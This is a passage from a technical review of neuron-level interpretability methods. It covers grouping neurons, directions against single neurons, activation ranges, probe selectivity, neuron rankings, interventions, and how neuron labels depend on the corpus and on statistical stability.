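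Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues found that 85 per cent of BERT's neurons are redundant. This is compatible with a property needing 35 neurons, because neurons that the study counted as redundant could be only weakly correlated, and such neurons can still contribute separate evidence. One property can therefore benefit from dozens of neurons in a network that could lose most of its neurons without harm to other tasks.

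Dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off neurons, also affects redundancy because it makes it risky for a network to depend on any one neuron. Sajjad and colleagues cite an experiment with GloVe, another set of fixed word vectors, in which a model trained without dropout had specialised neurons for word frequency, while one trained with dropout spread this information across neurons.

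A later estimate for BERT was much higher. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) took the neurons that respond most to a word and adjusted an artificial input to maximise their average activation. Optimising for a single neuron produced an input that did not resemble any word. They had to optimise for 250 to 450 neurons together before the input came close to one. This is a different quantity from the 35 dimensions, since identifying one word among 30,000 takes more information than identifying its tense. The number may also reflect the method, because an input vector in BERT has 768 dimensions and a small group of neurons leaves most of them unconstrained, so the input can end up far from any real word.

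### Newer ways of forming groups

More recent methods mostly group neurons by similarity. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) does this for image classifiers. It takes the 50 image patches that activate each neuron most and clusters them, so a polysemantic neuron might have one cluster of petals and another of leaves. Neurons that share a kind of patch are put in the same group. A neuron can therefore belong to several groups, which suits polysemantic neurons better than assigning each neuron to only one.

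Before grouping neurons, Cao and colleagues choose which ones to study. For each target neuron, they look for a small set in the previous layer whose removal most changes the target's top patches. They can't try every set, so they score neurons one at a time and take the highest. They then compare each target's chosen set with 100 random sets of the same size, which rarely do better. The chosen sets are therefore much better than typical ones, but 100 random draws from such an enormous number of sets are weak evidence that they are the best. Adding up individual scores also predicts the effect of removing a set less well as sets get larger, as we would expect if neurons overlap or interact.

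For language models, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group MLP neurons by what they do instead of by what activates them most. They compute how much each input token contributed to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token. Two neurons are similar if both profiles match. If x and y are the similarities of the two profiles, with negative values set to zero, the overall similarity is

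2xy / (x + y)

Suppose two neurons respond to nearly the same input tokens (x = 0.9) but push the output in opposite directions (y = 0). Their overall similarity is then 0, whereas a plain average of x and y would be 0.45. In a test that used 16 groups of neurons and questions about state capitals, only 0.1 per cent of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with 14.4 per cent for k-means, a standard clustering method.

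The groups are not sharply separated, however. The clustering scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, on a scale from −1 to 1 where values near 0 mean that neurons lie about as close to another group as to their own. Researchers also choose the number of groups by hand. It would therefore be premature to treat the groups as natural divisions in the model.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tests groups of features by asking a language model to pick, from 10 descriptions, the one that belongs to a given group. On 15 examples from Gemma-2-2B, automatically formed groups scored about as well as groups made by hand. This is a reasonable test of whether a group has a theme, but jointly informative neurons need not share one, so a method could pass while missing all of those neurons.

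Zhang and colleagues instead group SAE units by intersection, counting an input as an example of a concept only if every unit in the group is active. In one experiment, the best single unit for pictures of tench, a kind of fish, had an F1 score of 0.446, and five units together reached 0.768. For sentences from one-star restaurant and business reviews, three units improved the score only from 0.541 to 0.590. Adding units does not always help, because each new one excludes some genuine examples as well as false ones.

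Whether a concept needed a group also depended on the SAE. With a ReLU SAE, 13 of 15 concepts scored best with more than one unit. But for 12 of the 15, the best result overall came from a single unit in a Top-K SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the highest activations. The advantage of a single Top-K unit is partly misleading, because whether the unit is active already depends on the activations of many other units.

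In Gemma-2-2B, some intersections of two units represented concepts that neither unit represented alone. For example, one unit responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs related to sorting, and the tokens that activated both were mainly forms of "add", "insert" and "delete". Simple descriptions fitted 31 per cent of the intersections well. Others had no apparent meaning, even when the two units were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

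### Whether a weighted group is a direction

A linear probe on a group of neurons computes a weighted sum of their activations. This sum is the dot product of the layer's full activation vector with a direction that is zero for every neuron outside the group. A group of neurons that each partly represent a concept, with fixed weights, therefore defines a direction. Conversely, any direction in a 768-dimensional layer is a weighted group of at most 768 neurons.

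The two descriptions differ in what they claim about the axes. Saying that a group of 10 neurons represents the past tense makes the substantial claim that a direction with only 10 non-zero weights is good enough. This may stop being true if we rotate the layer, because the same direction would usually have non-zero weights on all 768 new axes. If the layer's axes are arbitrary, the size of the group is arbitrary too. A small group is therefore most meaningful in MLP activations, where Arora and colleagues found their small circuits.

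A list of neurons without weights gives less information than a direction. Ten neurons span a ten-dimensional space that contains infinitely many directions, and the same ten could represent the past tense with one set of weights and plural nouns with another. Two concepts can even share every neuron and still have perpendicular directions, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Much of the apparent overlap between concepts in studies that compare lists of top neurons could come from ignoring the weights.

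Bau and colleagues compared neurons and directions in the same translation models. They ranked neurons by how strongly each correlated with a neuron in another model, and ranked directions with SVCCA, which finds the weighted combinations of neurons that two models share most closely. Deleting the top 50 of 500 neurons lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on the BLEU scale, while deleting five directions lowered it by 15. The most important shared information in these models was concentrated in fewer directions than neurons, although deleting a direction usually changes every neuron slightly.

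Other groups, such as those defined by intersections, geometric means or joint information, cannot be captured by a direction in the same layer. An intersection has several boundaries, which a single weighted sum generally cannot reproduce. Cao and colleagues measure how strongly a group responds by dividing each neuron's activation by that neuron's maximum and taking the geometric mean, so the group scores highly only when all its members do. If two neurons have scaled activations of 1 and 0.01, their ordinary average is about 0.5 but their geometric mean is 0.1. It would help if researchers said which rule they use to combine the neurons.

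### Positive and negative activations

Some neurons seem to represent different concepts with positive and negative values, which would make the natural unit smaller than a neuron. Bau and colleagues found one in a model that translated English into Arabic. It was positive on present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and negative on past-tense verbs such as "published". Sajjad and colleagues call it a switch neuron. It was also negative on the irregular verb "held", so it was not just detecting "-ed". But it was weakly positive on plural nouns such as "videos", which end in "-s" as "recognizes" does, and it predicted tense with an F1 score of only 0.56.

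Dimension *b′* in the rotated eight-word example is a neuron of this kind, with an activation of 1.41 on the nouns and −1.41 on the past-tense verbs. If we count only positive activations as firing, we notice its response to the nouns but miss its response to the verbs. Methods that use absolute weights, such as Dalvi and colleagues' ranking, would list it for both.

The tense neuron could count as one unit or two. Present and past are two values of one grammatical property, so it is reasonable to describe the neuron as representing tense. Bau and colleagues found similar neurons in models for other languages, often with the opposite sign. The closest match in a French model had a correlation of −0.69 with the Arabic model's neuron. The sign given to each tense is evidently arbitrary, but the contrast between present and past recurs across models.

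In modern gated MLPs, a neuron's positive and negative activations are often less related. Arora and colleagues label the two signs separately in Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron in their agreement circuits is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another is negative on plural subjects in English and, less cleanly, positive on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". These are not opposite values of any obvious property. Separate labels seem justified because the two signs of a gated neuron respond to different input directions. Treating each sign as a unit would double the number of units in the model's MLPs.

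### Ranges of activation

Haider and colleagues divide each neuron further, into the activation ranges described earlier. Their main evidence comes from setting activations to zero to remove a target concept and checking the damage to other concepts. They compared zeroing whole neurons with zeroing only the activations that fell within the target's range, for half the neurons in one layer of GPT-2 and 30 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

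| Model and task | Target, whole neurons | Target, ranges | Other concepts, whole neurons | Other concepts, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, article categories | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, article categories | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Ranges removed the target concept almost as well and did less damage to other concepts. The improvement is impressive in GPT-2. In Llama, the other concepts still lost about half to two thirds of their accuracy, so it is very unlikely that each range belongs to only one concept.

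The width of the ranges helps to explain this. Each range extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the target's mean, so the ranges of two concepts with equal spread overlap unless their means are at least five standard deviations apart. If the means are two standard deviations apart, about 69 per cent of the second concept's activations fall within the first concept's range. At four standard deviations, about 7 per cent do. Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as limited for the most strongly associated neurons and greater for the rest. Masking 30 or 50 per cent of a layer inevitably includes many of those other neurons.

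Different average activations don't show that the model treats each range as a unit. If a neuron contributes a little evidence to many decisions, each topic will have its own average, and any set of averages can be put in order. In Llama, science news sat in the middle of neuron 1525's range, between world news and business. A later ReLU neuron that received only this value as input could respond to values above or below a threshold, but not only to those in the middle. A gated neuron could, because a product such as ReLU(z − 1) × (3 − z) is positive only when z is between 1 and 3. Llama has gated MLPs, so researchers could look for later neurons that respond only to a middle range of neuron 1525's values. If they found none, it would be more natural to read its value as a partial contribution to several concepts than as a set of ranges that each represent a concept.

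## What a match between a neuron and a word group proves

Researchers usually justify the label they give a neuron, a group of neurons or a range of activations by showing that its activations match a word group. When they conclude that neuron *n* represents concept *C*, they may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| *n* fires on *C* | Count how many members of *C* make *n* fire |
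| *n* fires only on *C* | Count how often *n* fires on anything else |
| A probe can read *C* from *n* | Predict membership of *C* from *n*'s activation on new text |
| The model uses *n* for *C* | Change *n*'s activation and see whether the model handles *C* differently |

One claim can be true without the others. For instance, dimension *b* in the eight-word example helps a probe identify past-tense verbs even though it never fires on one.

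Barez and colleagues would accept that a neuron corresponds to the concept "blue" if its activation is high on the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and if changing that activation shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. These conditions combine the first, second and fourth claims. Sajjad and colleagues say in their survey that a focused neuron "learns" a single concept, a description that could fit any of the four claims.

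### A neuron that fires on past-tense verbs and much else

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 words, of which 300 are past-tense verbs, and a neuron behaves as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Neuron fires | Neuron doesn't fire |
|---|---|---|
| Past-tense verbs | 285 | 15 |
| Other words | 1,140 | 8,560 |

The neuron fires on 95 per cent of past-tense verbs, so the first claim holds. The second fails, because only 285 of the 1,425 words it fires on (20 per cent) are past-tense verbs. Its IoU with the group is 285/1,440, or 0.20.

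Whether a probe can read the past tense from this neuron depends on what we mean by "read". The neuron carries information about tense, because the chance that the word is a past-tense verb rises from 3 to 20 per cent when it fires. But a classifier given only whether the neuron fired would be most accurate if it always answered "not past tense", which is right 97 per cent of the time and doesn't require the neuron.

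The same neuron looks far better on a balanced test set. With 300 past-tense verbs and 300 other words chosen at random, it would fire on 285 of the verbs and about 35 of the others. About 89 per cent of its firings would then be correct, and a classifier based on the neuron could reach 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Because these scores depend on how common the concept is in the data, a study should report that frequency.

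Knauer and colleagues score the first two claims separately. Their *saliency* measures how much information a neuron's activation and a concept label share, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their *selectivity* is the neuron's saliency for one concept divided by the sum of its saliencies for all the concepts in the study. If a neuron has a saliency of 0.3 for concept *C* and 0.1 for each of two others, its selectivity for *C* is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the researchers add seven more concepts at 0.1 each, its selectivity falls to 0.3/1.2 = 0.25. A claim that a neuron fires only on *C* is therefore always relative to the other concepts the researchers chose to test.

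### Whether the probe has learned the task by itself

The third claim usually rests on a probe, but a flexible probe can do well by memorising each word's usual tag, without finding any grammar in the vectors.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise. Its *control task* for parts of speech gives every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. "Cat" might become a determiner and "walked" a proper noun. Knowing English doesn't help, so the probe has to learn the tags word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Knauer and colleagues use "selectivity" for a different quantity.

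They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gains only 0.1 points on the real task and can learn random tags almost as well as real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to identify the word.

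Other researchers dispute what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, whereas its control tag never changes. Memorising each word's tag is therefore the best way to solve a control task, which makes the task a poor imitation of a linguistic one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone, since the model's vectors may contain information that helps.

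These objections are good reasons not to rank probes by selectivity alone, but a control is still useful if it tests for the shortcut researchers are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they had learned something besides position.

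A threshold on one neuron has almost no capacity to memorise words. But in a search over thousands of neurons, the best one will match some concept fairly well by chance. To account for this, Knauer and colleagues shuffle the labels many times and correct for the number of neurons and concepts they compare.

### How a bad ranking can beat a good one

Researchers who study individual neurons often train a probe, use it to rank the neurons, and then judge the ranking by how well the same probe performs using only the top-ranked neurons. Antverg and Belinkov object that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe.

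| | Ranking A | Ranking B | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 90% | 92% | 80% |
| Probe B | 70% | 75% | 60% |

The usual comparison pairs each probe with its own ranking of neurons. Ranking A then appears better because it scores 90 to ranking B's 75, although ranking B is better with either probe. Probe A does better even with random neurons than probe B does with the best ones.

Antverg and Belinkov compared three real rankings of neurons. *Linear* uses the weights of Dalvi and colleagues' penalised probe. *Gaussian* uses Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' greedy search, with a probe that assumes activations follow a bell curve. *Probeless*, Antverg and Belinkov's own method, uses differences in average activation.

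The tests covered 13 morphological attributes, such as tense, number and gender, in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. The researchers used layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT, which gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. They tested each of the two probes with all three rankings, the same rankings in reverse order, and a random ranking. They repeated the tests on XLM-R, another multilingual model, with mostly similar results.

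In almost half of the combinations, proper rankings did best, random ones came second and reversed ones did worst, as expected. In the rest, one probe with a random or even a reversed ranking could beat the other probe with its own proper ranking.

This is possible because many neurons carry some information about each attribute, so a good probe can extract information even from badly chosen neurons. The Gaussian probe was also less selective than the linear one once it had enough neurons, which suggests that it was memorising words. It did especially well on parts of speech, where a few pronouns and determiners account for many of the examples. In other combinations, the activations didn't follow a bell curve, and the probe was sometimes less accurate than always guessing the most common label.

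Comparing the rankings with the same probe is fairer. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but better with its own for larger sets. The Probeless ranking usually came third. These results show only what a probe can read, and the order changed when Antverg and Belinkov tested what the model uses.

### Shifting neurons instead of zeroing them

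The intervention test changes the top-ranked neurons on every word that has the attribute, lets the model continue, and checks which word it predicts. To change a feminine word to a masculine one, Antverg and Belinkov shift each selected neuron by

α × (its average on masculine words − its average on feminine words)

where α is 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and decreases to 0 for the lowest. A prediction counts as a success only if the new word has a different value of the attribute but the same lemma, or dictionary form. When the attribute is tense, changing "makes" to "made" is a success, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" is not.

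For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons in the Probeless ranking changed the gender and kept the lemma in 37 per cent of predictions. The total error rate was 49 per cent, so about a quarter of the errors were of another kind. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero never changed the gender while keeping the lemma, and the error rate was only 1 per cent.

Zeroing alone might not have revealed that the model uses these neurons for gender. Zeroing a neuron removes evidence for one gender without adding evidence for the other, and the remaining 718 neurons in the layer can supply the missing evidence. In most combinations, zeroing about 400 neurons in layer 2 had no effect on the output. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence against the fourth claim.

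Probeless did best overall in multilingual BERT, usually changing more words with fewer neurons than the other rankings. Linear was slightly better for English tense but needed more neurons. In layer 12, for example, it changed 51 per cent of words with 60 neurons, while Probeless changed 46 per cent with 30. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons the model uses, and that the information a probe can read differs from the information the model uses.

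The second conclusion is well supported, but the test favours Probeless. The test shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by that difference, so Probeless produces the largest total shift for any number of neurons. A fairer comparison would give every ranking the same total shift.

The 37 per cent result has two further limits. A shift of up to eight times the normal difference may push activations outside the range in which the model usually works. The researchers also left the words in the input, so the model only had to reproduce them. The result is good evidence that these neurons can change which gender the model outputs, but the experiment didn't test whether the model uses them to make an adjective agree with a noun. It covered only English, Spanish and French because it needs software that can identify lemmas and attributes.

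### Why a neuron's label depends on the corpus

Labels based on the texts that activate a neuron most are especially unreliable. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT and recorded the final-layer vector of the special token that BERT places before each sentence. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed between datasets. Those from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a Wikipedia dataset described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out or handling objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

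Each of these labels would look convincing to someone who had seen only one dataset. To find out how common this is, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

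Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the geometry of the vectors. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly in one dataset are therefore near one another and may share a pattern, while those in another dataset share a different one, and neither pattern establishes what the neuron represents. The annotators also varied greatly in how readily they saw patterns.

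Some neurons do have a consistent relation to words. In each dataset, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets, but that is far more than chance would produce. Reading the top ten sentences is a poor way to find these relations, because a sentence has many properties and those that stand out may not be related to the neuron's activation.

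The study examined BERT's residual stream, where the restrictive view doesn't expect single axes to be meaningful. MLP neurons might behave more consistently. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that this should be especially true of neurons tied to predicting one particular next token. The paper draws its texts from a collection of many datasets, and each set of examples includes texts from at least two of them. This is a reasonable precaution, but the paper examines only the texts that activate each neuron most, and a neuron may respond to other things at lower activations.

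Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, construct the input rather than rely on a corpus. They start with a mixture of words at each of five positions and adjust the mixtures to increase the neuron's activation, with a technique that keeps each mixture close to a single real word. They apply this method to a re-implementation of the image-caption network that Kádár and colleagues studied.

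One unit was a supposed "horse racing" neuron. The five words from the captions that activated it most were "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. A constructed input containing horse words and a misspelled "motorcycles" reached 13.32.

The unit is in the network's output layer, where each unit gives the score for one possible next word, and this one gives the score for "race". Because its role is known, it is a useful test of the two methods. Searching the captions suggested a label that was too narrow, and the constructed input came closer. But nobody would write "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", so constructing inputs can also reveal responses that never matter in practice.

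### When a label is statistically stable

Even with the right kind of text, a small sample can produce the wrong label. Yan and colleagues calculate how large the error can be when a method scores many candidate concepts and keeps the best. For accuracy, with *M* candidates and *N* independent examples, every candidate's measured score is within

r = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2N)

of its true score with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The concept with the best measured score is then at most 2*r* worse than the best candidate. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, *r* is 0.023, so the chosen label could be up to 4.6 percentage points less accurate than the best one.

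For IoU, *N* counts only the examples on which the neuron fires or the concept is present. With 100 such examples, *r* rises to 0.23, much larger than the average IoU of 0.059 that Mu and Andreas found for the best labels in an image classifier. Reducing *r* to 0.02 would take about 13,000 such examples. These are worst-case limits, so researchers may need fewer examples in practice, but a label for a rare concept still requires a large corpus.

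Accuracy was the most stable measure in Yan and colleagues' simulations, but stability isn't enough reason to use it. In the past-tense example, a neuron that never fired would have an accuracy of 97 per cent, and researchers could estimate that useless figure very precisely.

To test how stable a neuron's label is, Yan and colleagues draw 100 new datasets from the original one, allowing repeats, and label the neuron again on each. They report the smallest set of most frequent labels that covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. The set has one member if the same label wins nearly every time, and more if the winner often changes, so it shows uncertainty that a single label would hide. Their guarantee that the set probably contains the right concept assumes that this concept is among the candidates and beats the others by a clear margin. Their experiments use only image models, although the method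 would also work for text.

Resampling the same corpus can't solve the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found. Every new sample of Quora questions would contain questions about songs, so neuron 221 could get the same label in every sample and still get a different one on Wikipedia. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether a label is stable within a corpus and across corpora.

### The words that activate a neuron and the words it promotes

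All the labels so far, except the one for the "race" unit, describe a neuron by its input. An MLP neuron also has an effect on the output, and separate weights determine the two. Its input weights decide when it fires. It then adds its activation *z*, multiplied by a vector of output weights w_out, to the residual stream. If we ignore normalisation and later layers, this changes the score of a possible next word *v* by

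z × (w_out · u_v)

where u_v is the model's output vector for that word. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on "cars", and w_out · u_v is 0.5 for "are" and −0.5 for "is". It then raises the model's preference for "are" over "is" by 2 points. Someone who looked only at its input might call it a neuron for vehicles or plural nouns.

Arora and colleagues found both kinds of neuron in their subject-verb agreement circuits. In "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" and "near" were mostly in the middle layers and encoded the subject's number. Those at "cars" were in very late layers and encoded the upcoming verb's number. One late neuron fires before forms of "be" in several languages, so it is better described by the next word than by the word it fires on.

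*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) describes neurons and SAE units by their effects on the model's output. One of its two methods, TokenChange, increases a unit's activation and lists the tokens whose probabilities change most. Descriptions that combined input and output methods did best on both of the paper's tests, one of what activates a unit and one of how the unit affects the output. The output-based descriptions were often more abstract versions of the input-based ones, but combining the two sometimes led to a new interpretation of a unit.

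The difference matters when controlling a model. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives SAE units in Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. Both use the tokens that a unit's direction most favours when projected onto the vocabulary. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the unit, and the output score measures how well they match the unit's effect on the model's output. Units with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

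An association can even have the opposite sign to a unit's causal effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares scores that select SAE units by their activations with the effects of steering those units. In four sets of comparisons, the score and the effect had opposite signs for between 21 and 50 per cent of pairs. The scores were also typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects. The opposite signs are more worrying, because a score that is only too large could still identify which units help and which hinder.

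Another approach starts from the weights instead of a corpus. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) breaks a neuron's weight vectors into parts, has a language model describe each part, and combines the descriptions separately for positive and negative activations. These descriptions don't depend on the choice of corpus, but researchers would still need text to check whether they predict when the neuron fires.

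### The case for starting with correlations

A defender of the survey's definition can reply that a correlation is a legitimate first step, as long as researchers don't describe it as more than that. According to Joshi and colleagues, if activations in a layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, we can say that refusal is "decodable" from that layer, but not yet that the model represents refusal there. By the same standard, "this neuron fires on 95 per cent of the past-tense verbs in this corpus" needs no intervention to support it, whereas "this neuron has learned the past tense" suggests something about the model's computation.

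Correlations also make causal tests practical by identifying which neurons to test first. Matching thousands of neurons with dozens of word groups takes one pass over a corpus, but testing every pair by intervention would mean rerunning the model for each neuron and checking its output for each concept. Dalvi and colleagues took this approach in 2018, when they ablated the neurons their probe had selected and measured the effect on translation and language modelling. The general loss of quality showed that the neurons mattered to the model, but not that they mattered for a particular concept.

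Barez and colleagues agree that correlational methods are useful for auditing models, locating information and detecting problems early, but they don't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability. A probe for parts of speech, for example, may rely on word frequency, which only correlates with them, and later layers may never use the information the probe finds. Hassan Sajjad, the first author of the 2021 survey, is a senior adviser on this work, so the demand for causal evidence comes partly from researchers who wrote the broader definition.

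One test they describe, *amnesic probing*, removes what a linear probe reads. If w is the probe's direction and h is an activation vector, the new vector is

h − (h · w / |w|²) w

For h = (2, 1) and w = (1, 1), this gives (0.5, −0.5), and the probe's reading falls from 3 to 0. If the model then does worse on a task, the removed information probably mattered, unless the edit also damaged something else. If nothing changes, the model may have another copy of the information, as with the 50 Spanish neurons that Antverg and Belinkov set to zero.

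Saying that a neuron represents a concept requires causal evidence if "represents" means that the model uses the neuron for that concept. Requiring such evidence just to report a match would be too strict. Researchers also sometimes claim more than their interventions support. As Joshi and colleagues note, changing a model's refusals by editing a layer shows that the edit works under the conditions tested, but not that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism.

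Causal tests also need word groups. Antverg and Belinkov could tell when they had changed a word's gender only because they had software to label the model's output as masculine or feminine. A wrong or badly chosen label would affect that test just as it affects a correlation. And if a large enough shift in a neuron's activation changes gender, we still need correlation to find out whether that activation normally differs between masculine and feminine words.
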